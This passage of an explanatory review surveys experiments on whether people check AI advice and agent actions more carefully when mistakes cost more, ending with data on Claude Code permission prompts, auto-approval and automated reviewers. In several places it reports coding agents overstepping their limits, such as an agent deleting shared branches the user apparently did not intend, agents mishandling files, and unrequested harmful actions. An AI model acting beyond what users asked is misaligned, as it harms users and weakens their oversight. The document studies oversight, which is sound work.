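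An increase of eight percentage points is small for a reward that grew nineteenfold. In this task the choice rule reduces to an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^(−R/λ)), where R is the reward. A λ that gives 67% accuracy at 5 points implies more than 99% at 40 points, but participants reached about 71%. Averaging over people with different information costs exaggerates this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the standard information cost implies, and only 8 showed a stronger one. The rewards were also tiny. Only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest. People might respond differently when a database error could cost $50,000.

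Another of the experiments bears directly on the prediction that people will not look at output they already believe is reliable. Dean and Neligh told 54 participants how likely each answer was before they saw the screen, starting at fifty-fifty and going up to 85% for one answer. From each participant's choices at fifty-fifty, they calculated the odds at which that person should stop looking and always pick the favoured answer. Depending on the odds, 33% to 46% of those clearly past this point always picked the favoured answer, compared with 3% to 14% of those clearly short of it. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but more than half of the people who should have stopped looking still chose the unlikely answer at least occasionally.

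The standard cost also doesn't reflect that some things are harder to see than others. It implies that people will be equally accurate on all screens with the same payoffs, whether the count of red balls is 51 or 60. But in an experiment with 23 participants, each additional ball away from the dividing line raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. This omission is serious for anyone checking an agent's work. If a reply addressed to the wrong customer and one with two digits swapped in an invoice number would do equal damage, the standard cost implies that they are equally hard to catch.

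Dean and Neligh got a much better fit with more flexible cost functions. One version makes neighbouring counts harder to tell apart and raises the amount of information to a power, about four when fitted to the experiment on rewards. A little attention then costs almost nothing, but each further increase costs much more. This would explain why accuracy rose so slowly with the reward. It also removes the sharp thresholds in Ines's case, because even very reliable drafts are worth a quick glance. Her 3.5% and 21% are better understood as marking the region where careful reading is worthwhile than as the points where reading starts and stops.

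In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023), Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to make a task easier, and varied the reward for accuracy. People offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. Someone in Ines's position could therefore turn down a good checking tool for her most important jobs while thinking she had properly weighed the effort involved.

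Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) found in *Who Opts In* that when people choose whether to take part in a transaction, those who find learning harder decide on less information and are therefore more likely to be disappointed.

### Fact-checkers who could see how sure the AI was

Ines has to guess how likely each draft is to be wrong. Participants in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) did not have to guess, because they were shown the AI's chance of being right on each case. They judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. Beside each statement was an assessment from GPT-4o, such as "70% likely to be true", which the researchers had adjusted so that about 70% of statements with that label were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could also win $20 in a lottery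 that favoured accurate assessments.

The first stage, in July 2024, had 1,501 American participants, who judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. This is the pattern that rational inattention predicts, since the two kinds of mistake cost the same here and attention should be most valuable at fifty-fifty. Even so, participants kept working on statements where the AI was almost certain. (Some of that time went on reading the statement and entering an answer.)

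The second stage, in September 2024, compared several ways of dividing the work, and each participant judged eight statements under each one. Showing the AI's assessment reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements on which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. Nearly all of the reduction in time came when the AI was confident. People spent 7 seconds less when the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, but only 1 second less when it put the chance between 25% and 75%.

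This drop in effort mostly saved time with little loss of accuracy, though it can look like complacency. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right from their own research alone. For statements the AI rated as probably true, the drop in effort lowered this by about 0.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving the lottery aside, 0.3% of 35 cents is about a tenth of a cent, so spending the extra 7 seconds would have earned participants roughly 50 cents an hour. The loss was larger, at 2.7 points, for the less common statements that the AI rated as probably false. Overall, participants were 3.5 points more accurate, and faster, when they saw the assessments than when they did not.

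Whether a more precise AI improves results depends on how much it reduces people's effort. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, and people did better with a less precise AI.

The fact-checkers lost accuracy because of how they used their own findings. Rational inattention assumes that people correctly weigh what they have learned. If they do, someone who can see the AI's assessment should never do worse than someone who simply follows it. These participants did worse than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. They did better than the AI in between, and were right 62% of the time when it was completely unsure. Across all the statements in the first stage, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with participants getting 73.5% right and the AI alone 73.3%.

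Participants were far too sure of their own conclusions. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they reported as definitely true were false 16% of the time. In a simple model where the correct weight on each source is 1, they gave their own findings a weight of 1.6 and the AI's assessment 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting the slight neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, which rests on assumptions about how people combine evidence. In earlier work by Agarwal and others, radiologists weighed their own judgment about right but gave the AI far too little weight, so overconfidence may be more common among amateurs.

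The best policy in the experiment automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people only the uncertain ones, along with the AI's assessment. People had been spending more than half of their time on the confident cases, where their involvement made the results worse. Under the new policy, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9%, and the average time per statement, counting automated cases as zero, fell from about 45 seconds to 20.

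GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gets 86.4% of the statements right when it can search the web. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than full automation. If people saw Sol's assessments and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's own. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's assessments exactly as the 2024 participants responded to the same assessments from GPT-4o.

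## Do people check more when a mistake would cost them more?

When Dean and Neligh raised the reward for judging coloured balls correctly, their participants became somewhat more accurate, but they had no one else's answer to check. In other experiments, researchers gave participants an automated aid or an AI adviser and varied the consequences of a mistake. In most of these experiments, people checked more, or relied on the machine less, when the stakes were higher. The effects were usually modest, and the extra effort did not always improve the results.

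### Raising the price of an error

The most direct test of the expected-loss rule separately varied two of its terms, the cost of an error and the cost of verifying. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. On each trial they could accept the aid's answer or do the task themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the share of trials on which a participant agreed with the aid without doing the task.

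Participants relied on the aid less as errors became more expensive, as the rule predicts. They also tended to rely on it too little overall, so some of their checking was probably unnecessary. Most research on AI advice starts from the concern that people rely on it too much.

The result for the cost of checking is harder to explain. The researchers report that participants relied on the aid more when checking cost less. The rule predicts the opposite, because people should check more often when checking costs less, and every check lowers reliance as the researchers measured it. The experiment therefore supports the rule's prediction about stakes but not its prediction about the cost of checking.

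The younger adults changed their behaviour more than the older ones as the costs changed. The researchers suggest that older adults may have found it harder to keep track of the costs, and they advise designers of decision aids to state the costs explicitly. The age difference is tentative because each group had only 16 people, but it raises the possibility that some people who seem indifferent to the stakes have lost track of them.

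### A fall of half a metre or of seventy

Researchers can't expose people to serious losses in a laboratory, so another group used the fear of heights. In their study, 65 people wearing virtual-reality headsets played an operator at a transmitter on another planet. A capsule carried the operator up a mast to a spot where a signal had frozen. The operator then walked out along a ramp, taking real steps across the laboratory floor, and reset the signal by hand. The ramp needed one of six protective coatings or none, depending on the state of the atmosphere. With the wrong coating it cracked, and the operator fell if they didn't get back to the capsule in time. The ramp was half a metre up in half of the trials and 70 metres up in the rest.

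The operator could diagnose the atmosphere from four instruments. Two readings were enough to identify a problem, but confirming that there was none took all four. For 31 participants, an automated aid narrowed six possible problems to three, and they still had to take readings to find out which one they faced. For the other 34, it named the exact problem and the right coating, so they could skip the instruments. The aid never made a mistake, and the researchers told everyone that it was very reliable but that they should always verify it for their own safety.

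Participants who needed the readings to finish the job took as many with the ramp at half a metre as at 70 metres. Those who received a complete diagnosis took fewer readings, and they cut back more at the lower height. The gap between the two groups was 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. Height explained about 10% of the variation in how many of the necessary readings people took, after setting aside the variation due to other factors (partial eta squared). For people with a complete diagnosis, a trial lasted 42.6 seconds on average at 70 metres and 38.7 seconds at half a metre, though they may have used some of the extra time to cross the ramp more carefully.

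The people with a complete diagnosis took fewer readings as the aid kept being right, but the decline was much smaller at 70 metres. They reported no less trust in the aid at that height, so they seem to have checked more because a fall would be worse, not because they thought the aid was more likely to be wrong. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that stakes alone can change how much people check.

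This study can't show whether the extra checking was useful, because the aid made no errors for people to catch. Diagnoses were no more accurate at 70 metres than at half a metre. The researchers also excluded three people as outliers because they took no readings in any trial, despite being told to verify. Leaving them out makes the average increase in checking at 70 metres look somewhat larger than it was.

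### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Earlier experiments on risk gave mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) had people plan routes with an automated adviser and told them a story about hazards on the road. People relied on the adviser less when the hazards were worse. Sato and colleagues (2020) warned some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. The warning had no overall effect on performance, how people divided their attention or how much they trusted the automated aid.

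The type of aid may explain the difference. Sato's aid only supplied information, and height also made no difference in virtual reality to people whose aid only supplied information. Someone who has to look at the instruments to do the job can't look much less when the stakes are low. Perkins's adviser recommended a decision, which people could accept without further work. Two or three experiments are not enough to establish this explanation, but it fits an agent like Ines's, which delivers finished work that she can accept without opening any sources.

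Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people in a military navigation task relied more on an automated tool when the risk of attack was high. The alternative was a human adviser who gave no reasons and who, in the high-risk condition, always contradicted the record of past attacks. Participants may therefore have been rejecting bad human advice rather than being less cautious, and the study provides little evidence of how carefully they would check a machine that was their only adviser.

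Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that if they performed poorly, the session would run longer without extra pay. Trust in an automated aid helped to explain whether these participants followed it, but not whether participants who faced no such threat did. A person with nothing to lose can distrust an aid and still follow it because checking is a bother. Experiments without stakes may therefore underestimate how much people check when a mistake would hurt them. The virtual-reality researchers draw the same conclusion from their results, although even at 70 metres their participants verified less than they were instructed to.

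### Drivers who could watch videos

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a driving-simulator study, found a much larger difference in behaviour. Forty people rode in a simulated car that steered itself along 33 kilometres of motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over driving whenever they wanted.

On the low-risk drive the sun shone and the car drove reliably. On the high-risk drive it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well that drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

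| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time spent looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

These effects are large by conventional standards, at 1.13 standard deviations for takeovers and 0.72 for looking at the tablet. But the high-risk drive raised the chance of an error as well as the stakes. A car that drifts towards the next lane gives its driver reason to expect more errors, and the fall in trust suggests that drivers did expect them. The four drifts could account for the two extra takeovers even if drivers ignored the money. The study shows that people respond to danger as a whole, but it doesn't separate their response to the stakes from their response to the chance of error.

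The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. On a third drive, the car swerved well into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Drivers watched the road more after the first swerve and then less again, so they adjusted to the visible swerving within minutes.

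### Losing money for a wrong answer

Researchers can vary payment to change the stakes without changing anything else about the task. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with AI advice. Crowdworkers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review they gave a first answer, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that about half of the predictions were wrong, and did not tell participants how accurate the system was.

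Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 received fixed pay and 45 could lose part of a bonus for each error. Those 45 saw the reviews in two sets of eight. Each error took $0.80 from a possible $2 bonus in the high-stakes set and $0.10 from a possible $1 bonus in the low-stakes set.

Participants spent an average of 69.2 seconds considering the advice on high-stakes reviews and 62.6 seconds on low-stakes ones. When the advice was wrong, the averages were 66.5 and 56.0 seconds. The times varied so much from case to case that neither difference was statistically significant.

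Haduong and Smith also measured how well people used the AI's advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people in the high-stakes set switched to the right answer more often than people on fixed pay. When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people in the high-stakes set kept their answer about as often as people on fixed pay, while people in the low-stakes set switched to the wrong answer more often. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure leads people to use AI advice more appropriately.

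The effects were tiny, however, with an effect size of 0.023 for switching. If someone drew one result at random from the high-stakes set and one from the fixed-pay group, the high-stakes result would be higher only 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be lower. With 85 people, an effect that small could hardly be statistically significant unless the tests treated every judgment as a separate observation. That would overstate the evidence, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The tests also compared each set only with the fixed-pay group, not with the other set.

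Overall accuracy did not improve. It was 48% in the high-stakes set, 49% in the low-stakes set and 48% with fixed pay, so participants did no better than a coin toss under any payment scheme. In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI system also highlighted the words behind its prediction. The gain in switching was no longer significant, and accuracy was again 48% and 49%. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making, if "improves" means getting more answers right.

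*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments. The researchers asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, so they could avoid a loss without doing any research.

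Three of the five experiments varied the stakes. Some participants won $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Other participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The figures below are for participants who had AI advice, first without stakes and then with them.

| Experiment | Times they asked the AI, out of six | Questions they declined | Questions they got right |
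| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment rule stated once | 5.4 → 4.9 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Payment rule repeated at every question | 5.3 → 4.5 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown without asking | (always shown) | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes of ten cents a question made people ask the AI 9% to 14% less often and raised the number of right answers by half or more. They had little effect on how often people admitted they didn't know the answer, raising the share of declined questions by only a few points with or without AI advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that advice would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. Advice itself had a much larger effect, lowering the share of declined questions at either level of stakes. Without advice, participants with money at stake declined between 21% and 41% of the questions.

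When money was at stake, participants with AI advice got roughly 80% of the questions wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 6 cents a question. Those without advice lost about 1 cent a question, and participants in either group could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the AI. When the team tried newer models on the same questions, the models were often right on all but the hardest. In the first of the three experiments, people who had both advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so people this confident had good reason to answer. They took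 the stakes into account but were badly mistaken about how often the advice was wrong, much as Ines is with her client tables.

The experiments also don't show how people decided to overrule the AI, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. Those who rejected the advice may have searched the web or just preferred their own memory.

### When people can think the answer through

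*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a clearer improvement with higher pay. Participants solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that people can correct by thinking a little longer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. The other group had neither the bonus nor the feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the first group rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the second. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The first group was not just more suspicious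 of the chatbot, because then they would have rejected more of its right answers too.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so their experiment can't separate a response to the stakes from a response to the chatbot's errors. Someone who follows the chatbot and then learns that the answer was wrong has found out that the chatbot makes mistakes, and perhaps also that the problems contain traps. Either lesson would make them more careful on the next problem, even without a bonus.

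Even with both, people did almost 19 percentage points worse when they had access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers than when they had no chatbot. When they asked it for an answer, they followed its wrong answer more than half the time.

### What more effort can buy

Checking is more useful for the reasoning problems than for the hotel reviews. People who doubt an answer to a reasoning problem can work through it again and see the mistake, but if they doubt the AI's verdict on a hotel review, they can only reread the review, and participants in that experiment couldn't tell fake reviews from genuine ones. In the exponential model of checking, the participants' α was close to zero, and when α is zero, the best amount of checking is none, whatever the stakes. They spent extra seconds on high-stakes reviews, perhaps out of conscientiousness, but this didn't help them.

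Their flat accuracy therefore doesn't show that they ignored the stakes. Haduong and Smith's data on time suggest slightly more effort, but they are too noisy to be conclusive. A good test would need a task with errors that people can find and a record of what they looked at. None of these experiments has both.

The payments were also small, sometimes smaller than they look. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the loss per error was eight times as large in the high-stakes set, but three errors in that set wiped out the whole bonus, and a person who is right half the time will usually make at least three in eight reviews. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would increase the expected bonus by about 14 cents in the high-stakes set and 8 cents in the low-stakes set, so the same improvement would earn less than twice as much when the stakes were high. Participants spent about 53 seconds longer in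 total on the high-stakes set. At the guaranteed pay of $20 an hour, that time was worth 29 cents, about twice what they would have gained even if it had raised their accuracy from 50% to 60%.

For the film questions, replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour could justify spending up to 36 seconds on a search that was certain to correct a wrong answer, and less on one that might fail. Like Dean and Neligh's rewards, these sums are small, so a modest response to them is weak evidence of how people would respond to large ones.

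Simulated danger avoids the problem of small sums but has other limits. The people on the virtual ramp knew they could not be hurt, though they still rated the high ramp as riskier than the low one, and earlier research had found that virtual heights cause physical and psychological reactions like those to real heights. Their sense of risk also faded over the session, especially at 70 metres. If the same happens to people who supervise real systems, an hour-long experiment will overstate how much danger keeps them checking over a year. But someone who has seen a real accident may stay alert for longer than any simulation could make them.

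In nearly all of these experiments, the stakes were also obvious to participants, who could look down from the ramp or see a label with the loss for each error. How visible the stakes are seems to matter. When Marcoccia and colleagues stated the payment rule once, the share of questions that people with AI advice declined rose by less than half a percentage point. When they repeated the rule at every question, the share rose by 6 points, but they had also stopped asking for confidence ratings, and those ratings may have encouraged people to guess. An agent may ask Ines to approve a database change in the same words whether the database is the test copy or the live one. She would then have to work out for herself which approval could cost her $50,000.

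## Do people who supervise AI agents look harder at risky actions?

Developers who use coding agents answer permission requests like Ines's many times a day, often with their own files and systems at risk. The companies that make the agents keep records of the answers, and these records cover far more people than any experiment. They show how often users let an agent act without asking, interrupt it or refuse its requests, but they rarely show how dangerous the action was or whether the user read the request.

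### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions by default, but they could turn these requests off by switching to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

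Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced people. Anthropic concludes that users start by approving each step beforehand, which gives them little reason to interrupt, and with experience shift to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

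This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as deploying the code, and some of them may have done so because the step was risky. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interrupting is also a poor safeguard against an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

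Independent researchers have found a similar rate of interruption. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure, so they did most of their correcting after the agent had stopped. However, about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the developers are early adopters who knew their sessions would be public.

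### Complicated tasks and risky ones

Anthropic also examined tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that other companies build on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If complex work goes wrong more often, people seem to supervise least where errors are most likely.

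There are two likely explanations. First, approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Second, complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic could not test the second explanation directly because it cannot see how long the people behind these agents have been using them.

People could be supervising carefully under either explanation. Someone who reads the plan and the final result of a 300-step task may put in more thought than someone who approves a one-line edit, even if most of the 300 steps ran without them. The percentages are also upper bounds, because Claude judged human involvement from the transcripts and sometimes found it where there was none, for instance when the only human text was a message the agent had been given to analyse.

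Complexity is also different from stakes. A compiler in a test folder can fail harmlessly, while Ines's database change might be a single line. To get at stakes, Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. It then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both scales. These are some of the examples it gives:

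| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

People seem to give agents less autonomy on risky work, but these groups come from lists of the highest scores for either risk or autonomy, so they can't establish a general pattern. There are also exceptions, such as a group of actions that hid code for stealing passwords to online services. It scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though many such cases were probably security tests.

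The risk scores have more basic problems. Anthropic treats them as useful for comparing actions, not for measuring how dangerous each one is. Claude inferred the scores from the context of each call and often couldn't determine whether an action was real or simulated, or whether a trade went through. A score of 2.2 may also be too low for someone whose savings were in the cryptocurrency account. If Claude fails to recognise that a command is dangerous, it may run the command and give it a low score, so the most dangerous actions could be missing from the high end of the scale.

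### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, although it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

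But if 99 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a person who never reads anything approves 100%. The 3% of requests that people reject doesn't help much either, because they can reject a request for many reasons. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. Three users could each approve 97% of requests and offer completely different protection:

| User | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Share of dangers caught |
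| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads everything and is strict | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Rejects requests at random | 3 | 297 | 3% |
| Rejects only harmless steps they find unnecessary | 0 | 300 | 0% |

A reviewer can approve almost every request and still be good at detecting actions that go too far, as OpenAI found with an automated reviewer. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and has to ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval to go outside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. It refused 90.3% of constructed test cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI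 gives no figure for how many dangerous actions people catch, so its data can't be compared with Anthropic's on that point.

It may be sensible for people to approve most requests without reading them. If Ines takes 10 seconds to read a request, that costs her about 17 cents of her time. If one request in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage, reading each one prevents an average loss of at most 10 cents. If a request touches the live database, where the damage would be $50,000, the same odds raise that figure to $5. She should therefore read only the database requests, provided that she can recognize them at a glance.

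Many users have given up the chance to tell risky requests from safe ones. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many people had also written rules that let every command starting with "python" run unasked, and Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. Such a rule lets a script that empties a database run as freely as one that renames a file. Because of these settings, the 3% rejection rate covers only the requests that people still see.

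*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and uninformative approval requests to 31. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

### What does rejecting a plan show?

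Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts, and describes this as more frequent scrutiny. A user who rejects a plan has probably read at least some of it, which can't be assumed of a user who approves a command.

Still, much of the difference could arise even if users check plans no more carefully than commands. A plan contains many decisions, and objecting to one of them is enough reason to reject the plan. Suppose that users object to each decision in a plan as often as they object to a single command, 3% of the time. If the objections are independent, they would reject a plan with 16 decisions 39% of the time. Users may also reject a workable plan because they prefer a different tool, or because the plan made them realise that they wanted something else.

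Outright changes of mind seem to be uncommon. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's behaviour, and in the most common type, the user corrected the agent meticulously while keeping the same goal. Users who changed their goals partway accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and 8.0% of the others. Changed requirements were the reason for only 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample. But neither source examined rejected plans in particular, and a meticulous correction may concern taste as easily as error. To measure scrutiny, a researcher would have to plant flaws in some plans and see whether users rejected those more often than sound ones.

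Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission systems, notes that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. Plans and side-by-side views of file changes give them much more. In the exponential model, a person finds errors faster in a plan (α is higher), and a flaw caught there can't spread to later steps. Checking plans more carefully than single commands can therefore be a good use of time even if the person thinks no single action in the plan is especially risky.

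But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still issue a command the user didn't want. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have looked fine, but the agent searched for branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

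### One dangerous command among many requests

The most direct evidence on whether people notice a dangerous request comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in the same August post. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

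Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The same commands then went to auto mode, a feature in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. The tester rejected 6 that the classifier would have allowed, and both allowed another 110.

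The experiment shows that people can miss a plain danger most of the time. It is less clear whether they look any harder at dangerous requests, because the announcement doesn't report how often the same testers rejected ordinary ones. If they rejected 3% of ordinary requests, like users in general, they were more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous command. After 50 prompts, their 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands would be barely above that baseline.

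Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation for the decline, but differences between testers could also explain it. Anthropic does not explain how it decided when the dangerous command would appear, so testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than developers are with their own work. They had no code of their own to lose, so by the expected-loss rule they had little reason to read the requests more carefully than they thought the evaluation required. They also didn't know the project, while a developer might recognise at once that a command would delete a folder they need. On the other hand, people often try harder than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and the testers answered only 50 requests, while a regular user of Claude Code may have answered thousands. This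 experiment alone doesn't show whether developers at work would catch more or less than 13.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in a low figure for human reviewers, which supports its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams. It published the result in the announcement of that change, and it promotes auto mode as a way to keep its agent working for longer. The raw counts and the outside vendor make the result more credible, but no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The classifier's 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%.

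Data from actual use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. If they sensibly reserved manual approval for their most dangerous projects, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approvals were preventing some of it.

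The same post recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people read requests for such changes more carefully than the testers read the requests in the experiment. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it didn't compare higher-stakes dangerous commands with lower-stakes ones.

### Choices about everyday actions

An independent experiment with a different kind of agent found that people showed much better judgment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

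In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, so they clearly distinguished between the two. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision. Their approval rates for the seven unrequested actions were:

| Unrequested action | Share of people who approved it |
| --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
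| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

People treated the phone call as harmless and were most wary of the public post. Otherwise the stakes made little visible difference. People approved permanently deleting an old timesheet as often as they approved a $12 purchase, although the timesheet may not be worth much more than $12. With only 34 people, even the gap between the public post and the deletion could be due to chance.

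These participants rejected 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the gap. First, Yan described every action in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Second, the experiments used different definitions of failure. A participant who approved an unrequested call to the airport may just have liked the idea.

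### Wanting to be asked first

People's stated preferences depend strongly on the kind of action. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | Stakes, as designed | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result | Trust |
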